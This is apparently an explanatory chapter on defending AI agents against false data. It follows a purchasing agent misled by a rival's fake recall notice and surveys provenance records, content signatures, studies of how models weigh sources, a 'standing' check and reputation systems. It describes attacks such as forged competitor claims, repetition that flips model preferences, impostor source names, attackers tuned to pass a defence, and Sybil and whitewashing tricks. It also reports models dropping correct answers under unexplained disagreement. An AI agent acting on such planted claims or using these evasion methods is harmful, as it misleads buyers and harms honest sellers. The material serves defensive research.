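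Leading models usually flagged injected instructions in their summaries, but they rarely flagged false data, because a false record can look exactly like a genuine one. Fei and colleagues prove that no better summary can solve this. Let p_genuine be the probability that a system accepts an account number from a genuine record, and p_forged the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. For any system that has only the text to go on,

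p_genuine − p_forged ≤ TV

The total variation distance (TV) measures how well anyone could tell the two kinds of text apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). If forged notices are indistinguishable from genuine ones, TV is 0 and the system accepts both equally often.

The system therefore needs information that is not in the text. In their solution, the harness attaches a code made with a secret key to each user message on arrival, much like the codes in a macaroon, and preserves the messages word for word alongside the summary. The agent still works from the summary, but the program that sets permissions receives only the authenticated messages. None of the attacks succeeded in 40 test episodes. The method protects anything the user has stated, such as the clinic's $2,000 limit, but not details the user leaves open, such as the supplier, which the clinic manager never named.

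### The cost of keeping a record

Detailed provenance takes up storage, partly because a harness resends the whole context to the model at every step. Suppose a run has 20 model calls and each adds 2,000 words to the context. Storing every prompt in full takes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000 words. Storing each passage once, and recording each prompt as a list of the passages' hashes, takes 40,000 words plus the hashes.

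Queries can also grow large. In the printing workflow, each decision depends on the one before, and a part may have thousands of layers, so tracing the last decision to its origins can mean following the entire history. A forward search from a popular product page might reach every order that any agent placed after reading it. Wang and colleagues suggest matching the detail to the risk. Links between claims and sources may be enough for a system that only answers questions, while an agent that uses tools needs a record of where each argument in a tool call came from. Fuller records also expose more private information, so the clinic might not want the search firm to keep its prompts for years.

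### Signed images and documents

A harness can record that a photo came from supplier A's website, but not where A got it. Content Credentials can carry that information for images, video, audio and some documents. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or editing program attaches a manifest containing statements about the file's origin and edits, along with a hash of its content. The program's maker or user signs the manifest. If someone later crops the photo in software that supports the standard, the software adds a new manifest that refers to the old one.

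Suppose A's page showed a photo of a recall notice with B's logo. The harness could check the signature and the hash, and a valid manifest might reveal that A's design software produced the image. But the credentials survive some kinds of copying better than others.

| What happens to the file | What remains |
|---|---|
| Someone makes an exact copy | The manifest, which still verifies |
| Someone alters it in software that ignores the standard | Either no manifest or one whose hash no longer matches |
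| A website compresses it and removes the metadata | No manifest |
| Someone takes a screenshot | No manifest |
| An agent copies a sentence from a signed document into its context | The words only |

A publisher can add an invisible watermark to an image, or register a fingerprint of it, so that a verifier can find the original manifest in an online database even after compression or a screenshot. The match is approximate and may fail if the image has been heavily altered. A missing manifest proves little, because most files never had one and A could remove an unwanted manifest by taking a screenshot. The model normally processes only the picture or the text, so the harness has to check the credentials when the file arrives and store the result as a label.

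### A correct label on a false claim

None of these methods would detect anything wrong with the origin of the recall claim, because supplier A really did publish it.

Stricter labels do not solve the problem either. The manager asked for filters without naming a supplier, so the agent has to get the name from the web. *Standing, Not Truth* describes the same dilemma for an agent that has to choose a software package. The agent cannot do the task if the policy accepts only names from the user, but allowing names from the catalogue means accepting the attacker's names too.

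A proof of origin may make a false claim more convincing. In the same paper, a false statement about a competing package succeeded in all 72 test cases. When the researchers attached a valid signature from the publisher, it still succeeded in 69. In half of its replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

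## How language models weigh the source of a claim

Suppose the harness correctly records that the recall claim came from supplier A and passes that record to the model. The clinic benefits only if the model then gives the claim less weight than it would give a notice from supplier B or a safety regulator. Researchers have tested how models respond to source labels by keeping the text the same and changing only the name attached to it, a method psychologists first used on people.

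### Source credibility in people

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students short articles on four disputed topics. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Some students were told it came from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of students rated as trustworthy. Others were told the same text came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% rated as trustworthy. Across the four topics, the net share of cases in which students moved towards the article's position was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Students learned the facts about equally well from trusted and distrusted sources.

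Four weeks later the difference in opinion had disappeared, as agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen. Students may no longer have connected what they had read with who wrote it. The main analysis covered only 61 students, and psychologists later objected that the rise in agreement with distrusted sources was not statistically significant by itself. An agent's memory can lose the source of a claim in much the same way.

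In the 1990s, B. J. Fogg and Hsiang Tseng extended this research to computers. *Credibility and Computing Technology* distinguishes four types of credibility by what each is based on.

| Type | Basis | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Presumed | General assumptions about a kind of source | Regulators' notices are usually accurate |
| Reputed | Reports from third parties | A trade magazine recommends supplier A |
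| Surface | Appearance | A's website looks professional |
| Experienced | First-hand dealings | A's last ten deliveries arrived on time |

The article also separates expertise from trustworthiness. Supplier A probably knows a lot about air filters, but it profits if buyers believe that supplier B has recalled one. An agent that accepts A's claim about a recall makes what the article calls a gullibility error. An agent that ignores a genuine recall notice from B makes an incredulity error, so an operator cannot solve the problem by making the agent doubt everything.

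### Conflicting facts from invented sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied presumed and reputed credibility in 13 open-weight models. They created 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, products and places. A typical pair is two tables that differ in only one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model has to choose between them.

They first recorded the probability the model gave to A without any sources, then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured it again:

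source preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

If a model gives claim A a probability of 50% without sources, and 65% when a government agency backs A and a social media user backs claim B, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. "Preference" here means only a measured tendency. Every pair of claims appeared in both orders because models also favour options based on their position.

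Government agencies ranked highest, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. All 13 models favoured a fact with a source over one marked "No source available", and newspapers with a large circulation over those with a small one. The models' answers were less dependable when they were asked directly which source was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model's stated preference was significantly opposed to the one it showed when choosing between facts.

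The ranking did not hold under repetition. Schuster and colleagues compared a government agency with social media users in three ways and measured how much the average preference changed from its earlier value.

| Support for the social media version | Average shift | Version the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| One table credited to two users | 6.2 points | Government |
| Two identical tables, each credited to a different user | 33.9 points | Social media |
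| Two identical tables, both credited to the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |

The models responded mainly to how often a claim was repeated rather than to how many people made it. A claim might deserve more weight when two users agree on it, but not when one user posts it twice. Supplier A could exploit this by putting its recall claim on two pages of its website, and a search agent could accidentally produce the same effect by quoting the claim twice.

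Telling models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. The researchers made a copy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, and trained it to minimise

0.2 × D(original without repetition, copy without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original without repetition, copy with repetition)

D measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are. The larger term trains the copy to answer a prompt containing a repeated table the way the original model answers the same prompt without the repetition. The smaller term keeps the copy's other answers from changing much.

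They then tested the copy on types of source not used in this training, with a prompt to consider credibility. When a government source competed with a repeated fact that had no source, the shift caused by repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.55, a cut of 79.2%. The copy kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government source. This is promising, but it comes from one small model that chose between tables without reasoning first. A program could handle such a simple test by deleting the duplicate table. On the real web, two similar reports may be independent confirmations, and deleting one would discard evidence.

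### Familiar names

Tests with invented sources show how a model treats a type of source, but agents usually encounter real ones. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 mostly small models pairs of news stories, research papers or products with equivalent content but different source names. The larger models had stronger preferences and largely agreed with each other.

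Some of these preferences suited the subject. The models chose a paper credited to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health, but only 19% when it was computer vision. The clinic would want its purchasing agent to make similar distinctions. But small changes in how a source was named also affected the models' choices. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name and 53% under its X handle. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit a model's inconsistent ability to recognise which names belong to the same organisation.

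They also gave models left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about 3,855 news events. Swapping only the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles many models picked. An instruction not to favour any source did little, and sometimes strengthened the preference. A concrete instruction had more effect in a separate test with Amazon sellers, where GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time by default and 70% when told to prioritise price. The clinic would probably do better to tell its agent what to look for than to ask it to be impartial.

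Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested more recent agents on real search results. They used 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 4,822 requests covering shopping, accommodation and research papers. They compared items that met the same requirements and rotated each list of results so that every item appeared in every position.

Every model favoured some websites and avoided others in all three domains. All 12 favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target. Ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. To see whether these preferences could outweigh a better match, Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other. The percentages below are medians for cases in which the agent selected exactly one of the two.

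| Website of the worse match | Website of the better match | Agent selected the worse match |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

A list of requirements can miss real differences between items, such as a clearer description, so the 68% does not measure the effect of the name alone. To isolate that effect, the researchers swapped the website labels and kept the titles and descriptions the same. GPT-5.6-Luna then selected the same product 27.0 percentage points more often under a preferred website's name than under an avoided one's. The difference was 20.1 points for accommodation and 14.1 for papers. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the difference in shopping was 38.5 points.

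A buyer with no other information could reasonably favour some websites over others. In the same study, websites whose items met more of the requirements tended to have higher preference scores, so a website's name is some evidence of how well its items match. This reason is weaker when the search results already show that the other item is a better match.

A training experiment suggests how such a habit could form. Song and colleagues labelled products with the names of made-up retailers and trained three small models to choose the better product in each pair. In one version, the better product carried the same retailer's name 80% of the time. Afterwards, the models chose that retailer's product in 70% to 75% of tests between equally good products. When the name had been on the better product only half the time, they showed no preference. The models had learned to use the name as a shortcut,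 even though every training answer was correct.

The models relied more on the source when information was missing. When a product description left out the price, some agents justified their choice by saying that a preferred website was usually cheap. Adding the same price to both descriptions reduced the preference in all five models tested, by between 2.8 and 28.3 points. Telling the models that the website had no relation to the price made almost no difference. Telling them that the less favoured website was usually cheap did reduce the preference, but an operator who did this would be replacing one unsupported assumption with another, so looking up the missing price is safer.

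### Sources that should not affect an action

A policy may require an agent to ignore a source when making a particular decision. For example, an old note should not change the delivery address in a new order. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 450 tasks. Its policy allowed the user's current request, trusted records and explicit rules to determine an action, but not outside notes or outdated records.

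One study added a sentence to a task and ran the task twice, marking the sentence as trusted in one run and untrusted in the other. For example, when a customer wanted to exchange an item, the sentence either supported the exchange or said to cancel the order instead. Changing the label changed the agent's action in 5.4% of cases when the sentence competed with the correct action, and in 1.7% when the sentence supported it. With competing sentences, switching the label from trusted to untrusted corrected a wrong action in 4.0% of cases and made a correct action wrong in 1.2%.

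Error rates are a better measure of whether the models followed the policy. The models chose wrongly in 6.7% of cases without a competing sentence, 12.2% with one marked as trusted, and 9.5% with one marked as untrusted. The untrusted label therefore removed about half of the extra errors, whereas a program that enforced the policy would have ignored the untrusted sentence.

Stating the policy in the prompt helped some models much more than others. When the competing sentence was untrusted, stating the policy cut Mistral Small 3.2's error rate from 20.8% to 2.7% but did not help DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Across all five models, the error rate fell from 14.9% to 9.5%. All five were open-weight, and the label was a phrase in the prompt rather than a record from a working provenance system.

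A correct action can also hide the influence of a source that the policy excludes. In one task, a user authorised two bags for a flight, while an outdated preference was for four. Qwen3-4B correctly chose two. When Liao and colleagues removed the current authorisation, the model chose four, and when they also removed the outdated preference, it went back to two. An operator who tests an agent only with complete information would miss the outdated preference's influence.

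### Disagreement from another agent

The purchasing agent also has to weigh what other agents tell it. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) had five models answer 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medical, scientific and legal texts. They then told each model that another assistant disagreed, without giving a reason. GPT-4o mini gave up 10.0% of its correct answers when the other assistant was anonymous and 16.9% when it was described as a specialist.

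Changing an answer is useful if the answer was wrong. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are correct, *h* the rate at which a model changes correct answers and *b* the rate at which it changes wrong ones. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)b − ah

Revising answers improves a model's accuracy only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is its initial accuracy, b is the share of wrong answers it corrects, and h is the share of right answers it makes wrong. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and then makes 5% of those wrong, it loses 45, so it must correct 45 of its 100 wrong answers to break even. When a supposed expert disagreed with them, all five models fell short of this threshold and lost 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points of accuracy.

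Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its answers less often with the expert label than without it, so its loss of accuracy came from the disagreement itself rather than the label. Tang and Lin also tested four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-terra, on a smaller set of questions. When anonymous and expert sources gave these models the same argument, the expert label raised the rate of changed answers by an average of only 2.0 points. But all except Claude Opus 4.8 lost accuracy when an expert disagreed without giving an argument.

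Labels that have no bearing on a source's knowledge can also affect whether a model accepts its claim. In Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), *LLMs Trust Their Own*, 12 open-weight models faced seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer in 13.3% of trials when nobody belonged to a group. Models assigned to "Group Blue" adopted it in 16.4% of trials when the peers were also Blue and in 4.2% when the peers were Green.

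Adding one peer with the right answer did not reliably help. When that peer came from the other group, the model's agreement with its own mistaken group rose to 21.4%, averaged across several kinds of group. Asking the models to reason before answering roughly halved agreement with an unlabelled majority, to 6.7%, and removed most of the group effects. An operator could therefore gain more from having an agent reason first than from adding another agent to check it.

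Soffer and colleagues found that models followed a wrong majority more often when it consisted of AI assistants than when it consisted of human participants. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that human experts influence models more than other language models do. The word "expert" may explain the difference, since the human participants in Soffer and colleagues' group experiment had no stated expertise.

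### Scoring a message from attention patterns

An operator can have a separate program filter messages before they reach an agent, instead of relying on the agent to weigh each one properly. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter that uses a model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word contributes to the next step of processing. Attention has many components, called heads, and some respond more strongly to particular faults in a message.

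The filter, called A-Trust, works as follows.

1. A model processes the message together with the task and the earlier conversation.
2. For each head, the program averages the attention from the last word to the words of the message, across all the model's layers.
3. Six simple statistical classifiers use these averages to estimate the probability of a factual error, a contradiction, irrelevance, bias, unclear wording or poor writing.
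4. If any probability exceeds its threshold, the program blocks the message. For uncertain factual claims it first consults another model connected to Google Search.

The researchers trained the classifiers on examples that each contained only one of these faults. In tests with four types of attack, A-Trust flagged between 77% and 90% of the malicious messages and wrongly flagged 7% to 10% of harmless ones. A language model asked to rate the messages caught only 50% to 68% of the malicious ones. The program also kept a record for each agent and removed any agent with more than 80% of its recent messages flagged. This rule removed every attacking agent and no harmless ones, but the attackers in these tests misbehaved persistently.

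Most of the tests used Llama 3.1 8B. A-Trust scores the content of a message rather than the identity of its sender. Supplier A's recall claim was clear, relevant and well written, so only the factual check had much chance of catching it. A web search might have found no recall notice from B, or it might have found A's own page and counted it as confirmation.

### From preferences to a purchasing policy

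The clinic in the example for the logic of "says" could have a policy of accepting a recall only from the manufacturer or a regulator. A general ranking that puts governments above newspapers and newspapers above individuals does not help the agent apply this policy, because A and B are both suppliers. The agent has to consider how the source is related to the subject of the claim. Models do this to some extent when they favour a medical journal for medical papers, but naming the speaker did not stop a false claim about a competitor in the tests in *Standing, Not Truth*.

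It is unclear how many of these weaknesses current agents share. Website names had large effects on 2026 models, while expert labels had a smaller effect on newer models than on some older ones. The experiments on repetition, untrusted notes and arbitrary groups used open-weight models, many of them small, so their rates may not apply to the strongest commercial agents. Even a much lower rate would matter for an agent that places thousands of orders. To make the recall rule hold every time, the clinic needs a program outside the model to check who made the claim and whose product it concerns before the agent rules out B.

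## Checking whether a source is entitled to make a claim

The clinic needs a program that rules out supplier B only when somebody entitled to report a recall has reported one. *Standing, Not Truth*, an October 2026 paper by Yedidel Louck, Amit Dvir and Ariel Stulman, describes such a program and measures how well it works.

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) showed that the owner of a web page can get an AI search engine to favour its products, and pointed out that one site could hurt another by calling it unsafe. They left open how to catch such text, writing that doing so "might require determining the truthfulness" of what it says, which a search engine usually cannot do. Standing is a source's entitlement, given its verified identity, to make a claim about a particular subject. A program can often establish standing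 without knowing whether the claim is true.

### A false sentence about a competitor

In the experiments, an agent chooses between two software packages that do the same job. A package registry gives it each package's release date, download count and a description written by the publisher. In one case, connreef has a recent release and 4.2 million weekly downloads. Its competitor, poolwarden, has 61,000, and its last release is 14 months older. But poolwarden's publisher falsely claims in the package's description that connreef is frozen and that poolwarden is its maintained successor, and the agent installs poolwarden. The publisher used its own account, wrote only in its own package's description and gave the agent no instruction.

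The researchers built 72 such cases from 24 pairs of packages in four registries. With no defence, the false sentence succeeded in all 72 cases with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and in 59 with gpt-oss:120b, for a total of 131. In 180 control decisions without the sentence, neither model chose the wrong package.

Defences that check a text's origin, its influence or its fit with the user's goal let this sentence through for the same reasons they would pass supplier A's recall claim. *Standing, Not Truth* examines twelve such defences. CaMeL checks origin, and the description did come from the publisher's account. AttriGuard measures influence by weakening the outside text and having the agent decide again, but descriptions are supposed to affect the choice. Task Shield looks for instructions in outside text that do not serve the user, and the false sentence contains no instruction.

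Signatures and attribution did little to stop the attack. It succeeded in 69 of 72 cases with a valid signature attached, and in all 72 when the researchers rewrote each description as a quotation from its publisher. The model often repeated the attribution and then reasoned as if the claim were established.

A warning that nobody had verified the descriptions lowered the figure to 51 of 72, but it also changed 9.3% of choices between honest packages. The strongest label surrounded the false sentence with a note naming the speaker and an instruction not to base the choice on the claim, yet three attacks still succeeded. In one reply, the model misread the note as the registry's own warning about the honest package.

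### How the check works

Applied to supplier A's page, the check has four steps.

1. The program takes the speaker, *s*, from a record of who published the page. Here *s* is supplier A.
2. A language model other than the agent extracts the subject *u*, the attribute *p* and the value *v* from the text. These are B's filter, its recall status and "recalled".
3. The program looks up who controls the subject, and who else may make statements about that attribute.
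4. If the speaker has no standing, the program deletes the sentence and the agent chooses again.

The third step applies this rule:

admissible(*s*, *u*, *p*, *v*) = true if *s* = *u* or *s* ∈ Authority(*p*), and false otherwise

Here *s* = *u* means that the speaker controls the subject, and Authority(*p*) is the set of parties that the registry or the clinic has authorised to speak about attribute *p*. Neither condition includes the value *v*, so the verdict does not depend on whether the claim is true. A program can check whether poolwarden's publisher controls connreef just by comparing two entries in the registry, whereas checking whether connreef is frozen would require knowing its maintainers' plans.

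If the clinic has authorised a regulator to speak about recalls, the rule gives these verdicts:

| Speaker | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | Our filter costs $48 | Admitted, because A controls its own product |
| Supplier A | B has recalled its filter | Rejected |
| Supplier B | Our filter is not under recall | Admitted, even if B is lying |
| Regulator | B has recalled its filter | Admitted, because the clinic authorised it |

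Without A's sentence, the search agent would have no reason to rule out B, and the clinic would probably pay $1,640 instead of $1,920.

The program has to run before the search agent summarises A's page, because the speaker in the summary is the search firm, which doesn't control B's filter either. A strict policy would then delete everything the firm reports about any supplier, and a looser one would let the false recall through.

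Policy languages such as SecPAL could already express who may say what, but they need each statement to come with its speaker identified. The new step is to extract the statement from ordinary prose and take the speaker's identity from the registry. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) applies a similar rule to evidence about software, so that a passing test cannot count as proof that a person approved a release.

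### What the experiments found

The researchers first ran the check on honest text, using 645 pairings of competing Amazon products or packages from npm, a JavaScript registry. It flagged six, or 0.9%. Three of the five flagged npm descriptions did make a claim about the other package. For example, neo-async describes itself as a faster replacement for async. The other two npm flags came from mistakes in matching names.

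They then compared several defences on the 131 successful attacks and on 348 pairings of honest npm packages.

| Defence | Attacks stopped, of 131 | Honest choices changed, of 348 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing check, delete the flagged sentence | 130 | 0 |
| Standing check, delete the whole flagged description | 131 | 0 |
| Delete every description | 131 | 40 |
| AttriGuard | 7 | 24 |
| CaMeL, trusting no search results | 131 | 348 (all refused) |
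| CaMeL, trusting each publisher | 0 | 0 |

The one attack that survived sentence deletion had a second sentence, in which the attacker praised its own package.

The standing check removed text from only 3 of the 348 honest pairings. The researchers also tested deletion without this check, cutting any sentence that a language model identified as a claim about the competitor. This removed 6% of all description text in the run with gpt-oss:120b and 14% in the run with Gemini. The affected publishers lost 72% and 58% of their descriptions, respectively. In about half of the deleted passages that the researchers inspected, publishers were only describing their own packages. The deletions changed 12 of 706 choices, of which the researchers judged four worse, six neutral and two better.

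On 13 further models, many of them small, the attack succeeded in 426 of 840 decisions (50.7%). The rate ranged from none of 24 for GPT-5.5 to 63 of 72 for Mistral Nemo, and Claude Opus 5 chose the attacker's package in 10 of 24. When the researchers deleted the false sentence, 44 of the 426 successful attacks (10.3%) still worked. Some of these were the models' own mistakes, since they still chose the attacker's package in 28 cases after the researchers deleted its whole description. One small model often mistook the earlier of two dates for the later. The researchers had predicted that the attack would still work without the false sentence on at most one model, but it did on seven.

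Attackers who knew about the check had little success. One automated attacker received a description of the check and of a second filter, and wrote sentences designed to pass both. Most of the sentences passed, but they changed only 6 of 348 decisions because they were too vague to persuade the agent. Attributing the false claim to unnamed third parties kept most of its effect on the agent, but the check flagged it in all 72 cases.

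Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) had earlier tested the attack on shopping agents in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*. A false claim about a cheaper product, such as that it was discontinued, led Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to recommend a more expensive one in 73.3% of 90 scenarios. Checks on the signed cart rejected none of the 68 resulting carts they tested, because each listed a real product at its displayed price. As a fallback, the researchers have the agent ask the user before it spends more than the cheapest match would cost, unless the user has set a budget. The clinic manager did set one, so the agent would spend $1,920 without asking her. The standing check later flagged 89 of the 90 descriptions.

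False claims were much less effective in another shopping test, where the agent had to choose by star rating and could see the ratings. They changed at most 4 of 59 choices. An agent is probably easier to mislead about a recall, because a product page rarely has anything to check the claim against.

### True warnings

A rule that discards competitors' claims about each other also discards the true ones. If supplier A had tested B's filters, found that they shed fibres into the air and reported this on its page, the program would delete the report. *Standing, Not Truth* concedes that a registry that authorises no outside experts "will suppress legitimate warnings", and suggests authorising recognised security teams to report software flaws.

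In a 1979 policy statement, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) called truthful comparative advertising an important source of information for consumers and said that it can lower prices. The FTC objected to industry codes that demand stronger proof for comparisons than for a seller's claims about itself. The standing rule is stricter than those codes, because it would delete A's accurate statement that its filter outlasts B's but keep a false one that A's filter lasts ten years. The clinic is free to ignore what rivals say about each other, but a large marketplace that deleted such statements for every buyer would come closer to what the FTC criticised.

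Reviewers and whistleblowers are in a similar position, because they don't control the products they write about. The clinic could authorise a testing laboratory in advance, but not a nurse who discovers a fault next month.

Instead of deleting a claim from a speaker without standing, an agent could treat it as a reason to check with someone who has standing. For recalls this is often practical. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has a recall database that software can query. The data goes back to 1973 and includes company names, brands and some product codes, and CPSC encourages online shops to use it to stop selling recalled products automatically. If B's filter appeared there, the agent would rule it out on the regulator's authority, and if it didn't, the agent would have good reason to doubt A. An honest rival would lose little, since its warning would still trigger the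 search.

An official list is much less useful for a defect that nobody has acted on yet. According to GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by the US Congress's auditors, companies recalled 3,934 medical devices between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, all voluntarily. ProPublica reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has forced device makers to recall a product only four times, most recently in 1992. A product may therefore be missing from the list only because its maker has not acted. GAO also found that staff shortages at the FDA can make the recall process less efficient.

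The agent could therefore look up every claimed recall automatically and show the manager any other serious safety claim with its source. Rivals could abuse this too, by making accusations that delay B's sales while the manager investigates. But a delay is easier to fix than a lost sale that B never hears about. The experiments tested only deletion and labels, so it is unknown how well agents would carry out these checks.

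Agents could also keep the claim and restrict its use. *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent's memory. The agent can use a statement from a web page to answer questions about what the page says, but not as a fact, a preference or a permission. The clinic's agent could still tell the manager what A wrote about B, but could not use it to choose a supplier. With GPT-5.6-terra, this lowered the success rate of attacks on memory from 26.7% to 2.6%. Labelling the restricted statements instead of withholding them gave a rate of 6.2%. These attacks mostly tried to pass off a page's words as the user's own wishes or rules. Li and colleagues place plain false facts outside their system's scope.

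### What the check misses

Supplier A could avoid mentioning B by writing that clinics should buy only filters certified under a particular scheme, which only A has joined. This gives the program a criterion for the decision instead of a claim about a competitor, which leaves it no subject to look up.

The program can also misread the text. It matches products by name, and names overlap or differ between registries. The two models that searched the same 600 pairs for competitor claims flagged similar numbers of pairs, but mostly different ones, so an operator can't rely on a single verdict. The tool that picks out sentences for deletion also confused data with instructions. An early version followed the agent's instruction to choose a package, which appeared in the text it was examining. A later version deleted the user's selection criterion in 6 of 28 removals. This stopped when the researchers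 separated the task from the data. All the tests were in English, and the researchers wrote the false package descriptions themselves.

A package registry records which account controls each package, but the open web has no general equivalent. The clinic would have to establish that the page belongs to A, which product the claim refers to, and who controls that product. If B only resells a filter, the manufacturer may be the better authority on a recall.

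The largest gap in checking standing is that it doesn't catch false claims a seller makes about itself or its products, because the seller is entitled to make claims about them. One published attack, ToolHijacker, optimises the description of the attacker's own tool, and a check of standing would let the whole description through. Similarly, if supplier A falsely advertises its filter as hospital-grade, the program will leave the sentence in place. To catch the false claim, the clinic would need a test of the filter or some record of how A's earlier claims turned out.

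## Scoring agents by their past conduct

If supplier A's last twenty product claims were accurate, the clinic has some reason to believe the twenty-first. A reputation system turns such a history into a numerical estimate of how well an agent or company will perform next time. Auction sites such as eBay made the idea familiar in the 1990s, and researchers studying software agents had worked out most of the mathematics by 2006. Registries that follow ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, now publish ratings of AI agents.

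### A score from good and bad reports

Suppose the clinic's purchasing agent has to choose between several search agents and can look up how earlier customers rated them. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, treat every job as an event with an unknown probability of success. Before any reports arrive, every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Good reports then shift the weight towards high probabilities and bad reports towards low ones, along a curve that statisticians call a beta distribution. After *r* good and *s* bad reports, the mean of the curve is

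score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

| Search agent | Good reports | Bad reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 8 | 2 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| Careless agent | 2 | 8 | 3/12 = 0.25 |
| Careless agent under a new name | 0 | 0 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Careless agent with 50 fake good reports | 52 | 8 | 53/62 = 0.85 |

The careless agent doubles its score by abandoning its name and registering again, a tactic researchers call whitewashing. It does even better with a Sybil attack, in which it invents 50 customers who each report a perfect job, and ends up scoring above the careful agent. Jøsang and Ismail leave both problems aside by assuming that the system authenticates everyone and that nobody can change identity.

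Their system can also give recent reports more weight. Each time a report arrives, the system multiplies the old totals of good and bad reports by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, the careful agent scores 0.66 if its two bad reports are the latest and 0.79 if they are the oldest. With the same factor, even an agent that has never failed cannot score above 0.92, because its early successes count for less with each new report.

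No formula can correct for faults that raters fail to notice. After the filter order, the clinic would have rated both agents well, because it received 40 working filters for less than the limit. Supplier B had a complaint, but it was not a customer, so it would not have rated them. Raters who notice a fault may also not report it. *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* cites research that found eBay ratings were almost always positive. Buyers' and sellers' ratings were also closely correlated, which suggested that people were returning favours and retaliating.

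### Whose reports count

Jøsang and Ismail let the system discount each report according to the rater's own score. A report from a rater with no record then has no weight, which would make the 50 invented customers useless. But nobody has a record when a marketplace opens, so no report would count at first, and somebody has to decide which raters to trust before there is any evidence.

EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed at Stanford in 2003 for file-sharing networks, makes this decision explicit. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* has the network's designers choose a few participants to trust in advance.

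1. Each agent *i* subtracts its bad experiences with agent *j* from its good ones, and counts any negative result as zero.
2. It divides these results by their total, which gives shares *cᵢⱼ* that add up to 1. An agent therefore has a fixed amount of trust to hand out, however lavishly it praises its friends.
3. The system recalculates every agent's score *t* until the scores stop changing:

new tⱼ = (1 − a) × (c₁ⱼt₁ + c₂ⱼt₂ + … + cₙⱼtₙ) + a × pⱼ

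Here *pⱼ* is agent *j*'s share of the advance trust, and the constant *a* sets how much the advance trust matters. An agent that has had no good experiences with anyone passes its trust to the pre-trusted agents.

Take three agents, P, X and Y, and let *a* be 0.2. X and Y belong to the same fraudster and give each other all their trust. P is honest and has had no good experiences with either.

| Agent | Advance trust shared equally | All advance trust in P | All advance trust in P, after X does one good job for P |
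|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| X | 0.45 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Y | 0.45 | 0 | 0.36 |

When P is trusted in advance, the fraudster gains nothing from mutual praise. But X can undo most of this protection by doing one good job for P. X is then the only agent P has rated well, so it receives all the trust P has to give and passes it on to Y, which has never done any work for anyone. The effect would be smaller with more honest agents, because P would divide its trust among them.

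Kamvar and colleagues found the same pattern in larger simulations. When 40% of participants were malicious and praised each other, about 87% of downloads were bad without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. A good part of that 10% came from honest participants' mistakes. Attackers did better when some of them served only good files and used the trust they earned to promote others that served bad ones. They had to serve about 400 good files to spread 5,000 bad ones, while attackers who each served both kinds had to serve more than 1,000 good files to spread as many.

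In TRAVOS (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006), a model for software agents in large shared computing networks, each agent judges its own witnesses. The agent first uses the same beta formula to calculate a score from its direct experience. It then calculates its confidence in that score, which is the probability that the true success rate lies within a chosen distance of it. With a distance of 0.1, eight good jobs and two bad ones give a confidence of about 58%, while 80 good and 20 bad give about 99%. The agent asks witnesses for their opinions only if its confidence is too low.

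TRAVOS discounts a witness whose earlier opinions turned out to be wrong. Many other systems discount whoever disagrees with the majority, which helps an attacker who controls the majority. TRAVOS avoids this weakness, but it needs a history of each witness's opinions, and strangers on the open web rarely have one.

Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006) presented the FIRE model in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*. FIRE deals with missing history by combining evidence from four sources, and *Trust and reputation in open multi-agent systems*, a thesis on the model, lists them.

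| Source of trust | Example for a search agent |
|---|---|
| Direct experience | The clinic's own earlier searches with it |
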